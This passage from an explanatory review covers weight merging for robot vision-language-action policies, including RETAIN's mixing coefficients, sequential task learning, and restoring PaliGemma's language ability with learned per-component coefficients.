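Yadav and colleagues think the lead was smaller because the simulated base policy was trained on only 5,300 demonstrations and had less general ability to pass on. They tested this on the real plate task with three base policies, trained on 20,000 DROID demonstrations, on all of DROID, and on DROID plus the company's data. In altered scenes, merging outperformed co-fine-tuning by more when the base policy was trained on more data. In the original scene, the amount of data made little difference.

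### The learning rate and the choice of α

Wortsman and colleagues found that lower learning rates left a fine-tuned CLIP more accurate on shifted images. In the simulator, a lower rate helped the policy keep its earlier tasks but made it worse on altered versions of the new task. This is likely because CLIP could already classify ImageNet before fine-tuning, while the pretrained policy could barely do the new task and didn't fully learn it when the rate was too low.

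Stopping early did not solve the problem either. Yadav and colleagues found that the direction in which the weights moved kept changing from one stretch of 100 updates to the next. A merged policy, which lies on the straight line between the first and last weights, therefore differs from every checkpoint along the path that training took.

The base policy's weakness on the new task also limits how much weight it can have in the mixture. In the simulator, mixtures too close to the base policy scored near zero on the altered scenes, and the best ones gave 70% to 90% of the weight to the fine-tuned policy. On the real robot, 50% usually worked well. Yadav and colleagues chose the mixing coefficient α on one altered scene and reported results separately for two others. Choosing α this way requires an altered scene for testing, which is easier to set up for a robot than collecting labelled images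 from an unknown distribution.

### Merging only the language model

The best α can differ between the three parts of a policy. On a simulated task of putting mugs on plates, Yadav and colleagues varied α separately for the vision encoder, the language model and the action module. The language model's α mattered most, and its best value was 0.8. The other two parts worked best with their fine-tuned weights unchanged.

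Across all three simulated tasks, merging only the language model worked about as well on altered scenes as merging everything. This suggests that the changes that stop a policy from generalising are mostly in the language model, and that undoing a small part of them there is enough.

The general ability is not necessarily about language, because the language model also processes the image vectors and could hold much of what the policy knows about objects and positions. It is also the largest of the three parts, so merging it should have the largest effect. The new task seems to need some change to the language model, because RETAIN did better than fine-tuning with the language model frozen. Yadav and colleagues tested language-only merging just in simulation, where the base policy had the least general ability to preserve.

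### Learning two tasks in a row

RETAIN can also add skills one after another. Let $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ be the pretrained policy's weights and $\delta_1$ the change from fine-tuning on the first task. After merging, the policy has the weights $\theta_{\text{pre}}+\alpha\delta_1$. Fine-tuning on the second task starts from there and adds $\delta_2$, so merging again gives

$$\tilde\theta_2=\theta_{\text{pre}}+\alpha\,\delta_1+\alpha\,\delta_2$$

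The second merge therefore doesn't shrink the first task's change further, although $\delta_2$ may still interfere with it. On the real robot, Yadav and colleagues taught the plate task first and the whiteboard task second, with α = 0.5. The final policy outperformed one co-fine-tuned on the same sequence, on both tasks and in both original and altered scenes. Two tasks are too few to show how many skills this method could add.

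Forgetting may be less of a problem when some old data is available. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that large pretrained policies forget much less than small ones trained from scratch, if training occasionally reuses a little data from old tasks. This fits the finding that co-fine-tuning almost always preserved earlier tasks better than training on the new demonstrations alone. Unlike merging, however, co-fine-tuning didn't reliably help with altered versions of the new task.

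### Restoring the original model's language ability

RETAIN starts with a policy that has already been fine-tuned from a vision-language model on robot data. This fine-tuning damages the model's ability to describe images and answer questions. In *Bring Back Language to Actions*, Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) tried to restore this ability by merging the policy with the model it came from. They used PaliGemma, a vision-language model with about 3 billion parameters, and two policies built on it, π0-FAST and π0.5.

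For each layer, they subtract PaliGemma's weight matrix from the policy's to get the difference Δ. Singular value decomposition then splits Δ into rank-one pieces $\sigma_k u_k v_k^{\top}$, ordered from strongest to weakest. The merged layer adds each piece back to PaliGemma's weights with its own coefficient $\alpha_k$ between 0 and 1:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_{\text{VLM}}+\sum_k\alpha_k\,\sigma_k u_k v_k^{\top}$$

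The layer is PaliGemma's when every coefficient is 0 and the policy's when every coefficient is 1. Suppose Δ, the difference between the two layers' weights, has one piece that damages language and another that is needed for moving the arm. A single α of 0.5 leaves half of the damage and removes half of the skill. Using separate coefficients, 0 for the first piece and 1 for the second, removes all the damage and keeps all the skill.

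Gradient descent chooses the coefficients while both source models stay frozen. The loss is

$$L=\lambda_1L_{\text{text}}+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\alpha\|\pi_{\text{VLM}})+\lambda_3L_{\text{act}}+\lambda_4\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\alpha\|\pi_{\text{VLA}})$$

The first two terms reward captions like PaliGemma's, and the last two reward actions like the policy's. The training data consists of 5,000 captions by PaliGemma and 5,000 action predictions by the policy, all for LIBERO images. Training the about 380,000 coefficients takes roughly three hours on one GPU.

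The table gives accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs. It also gives average success on three groups of LIBERO tasks and on three kitchen tasks from RoboCasa, a harder simulator. AdaMerging learns one coefficient per layer, here with the same loss.

| Model | Visual questions | LIBERO | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 53.8% | 0% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 9.9% | 80.0% | 78.3% |
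| Plain average with π0-FAST, α = 0.5 | 21.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain average with π0-FAST, α = 0.9 | 9.0% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Learned coefficients, π0-FAST | 28.9% | 71.4% | 65.0% |
| π0.5 | 8.2% | 91.3% | 51.3% |
| AdaMerging, π0.5 | 38.2% | 4.3% | – |
| Learned coefficients, π0.5 | 48.7% | 90.2% | 45.0% |

For π0.5, the method recovers nearly nine tenths of the lost accuracy on visual questions and lowers the LIBERO score by about one point. The recovery extends beyond simulated scenes to the ordinary photographs in VQAv2. π0-FAST recovers less than half of its lost accuracy and loses more of its skill on robot tasks. Aissi and colleagues suspect this is because π0-FAST produces words and actions through the same output layer.

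The learned coefficients were close to 0 for the strongest pieces and much higher for the weaker ones. For π0.5, they averaged 0 for the 200 strongest pieces of each layer and reached about 0.8 for weaker pieces. The policy can therefore keep its robot skill without the largest changes from robot training, provided that many small changes remain.

A second experiment supports this. When Aissi and colleagues used only the 16 strongest pieces of each layer, success on LIBERO was 0%, and they needed at least 1,024 pieces to exceed 90%. They also conclude that recovering language needs only a few pieces, but this follows largely from the set-up, because leaving out most of the pieces brings the model close to PaliGemma, which can already write captions.

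All these tests took place in simulation, and Aissi and colleagues don't report how many trials each success rate is based on. They trained the coefficients on LIBERO images and did not test altered versions of its tasks. The study therefore provides evidence about keeping old abilities but little evidence about robustness to distribution shift.

### Where the comparison with classifiers breaks down

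Plain weight averaging works in RETAIN but fails completely between PaliGemma and its policies, plausibly because those models are further apart. RETAIN averages two policies that are 500 to 10,000 updates apart. PaliGemma and its policies are separated by all of robot training, and the cosine similarity of their weights falls from above 0.8 in the first layers to about 0.65 or 0.7 in the last. Theories of why averaging works for CLIP also assume that fine-tuning changed the weights only slightly.

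A shared starting point also matters for merging. In *MergeVLA*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) merged policies they had fine-tuned separately on different tasks, and the merged policies almost never succeeded. About three quarters of the parameters mattered to only one of the tasks. The action modules had also started from random weights, and their last layers were too different to average usefully. Fu and colleagues got merging to work by redesigning the action module and keeping some parts separate for each task, so the result is no longer a plain average.

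Movements also tolerate less error than class scores. A classifier is right as long as the correct class has the highest score, so small changes to the scores often don't change its answer. Fu and colleagues point out that in precise manipulation, a small deviation can make the attempt fail.

Effective robustness is harder to measure for robots than for image classifiers. Taori and colleagues fit their baseline to 78 ordinary ImageNet models. Testing 78 robot policies on one task, with ten trials in each of three scenes, would take 2,340 trials on a physical robot. Neither Yadav and colleagues nor Aissi and colleagues fit a baseline, so their results measure only relative robustness.

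If two policies do equally well on the task as demonstrated, their robustness can be compared without a baseline, as it was for CLIP and the ResNet-101. RETAIN's whiteboard result is close to such a comparison, but ten trials are too few to show that the two policies do equally well on the task as demonstrated.
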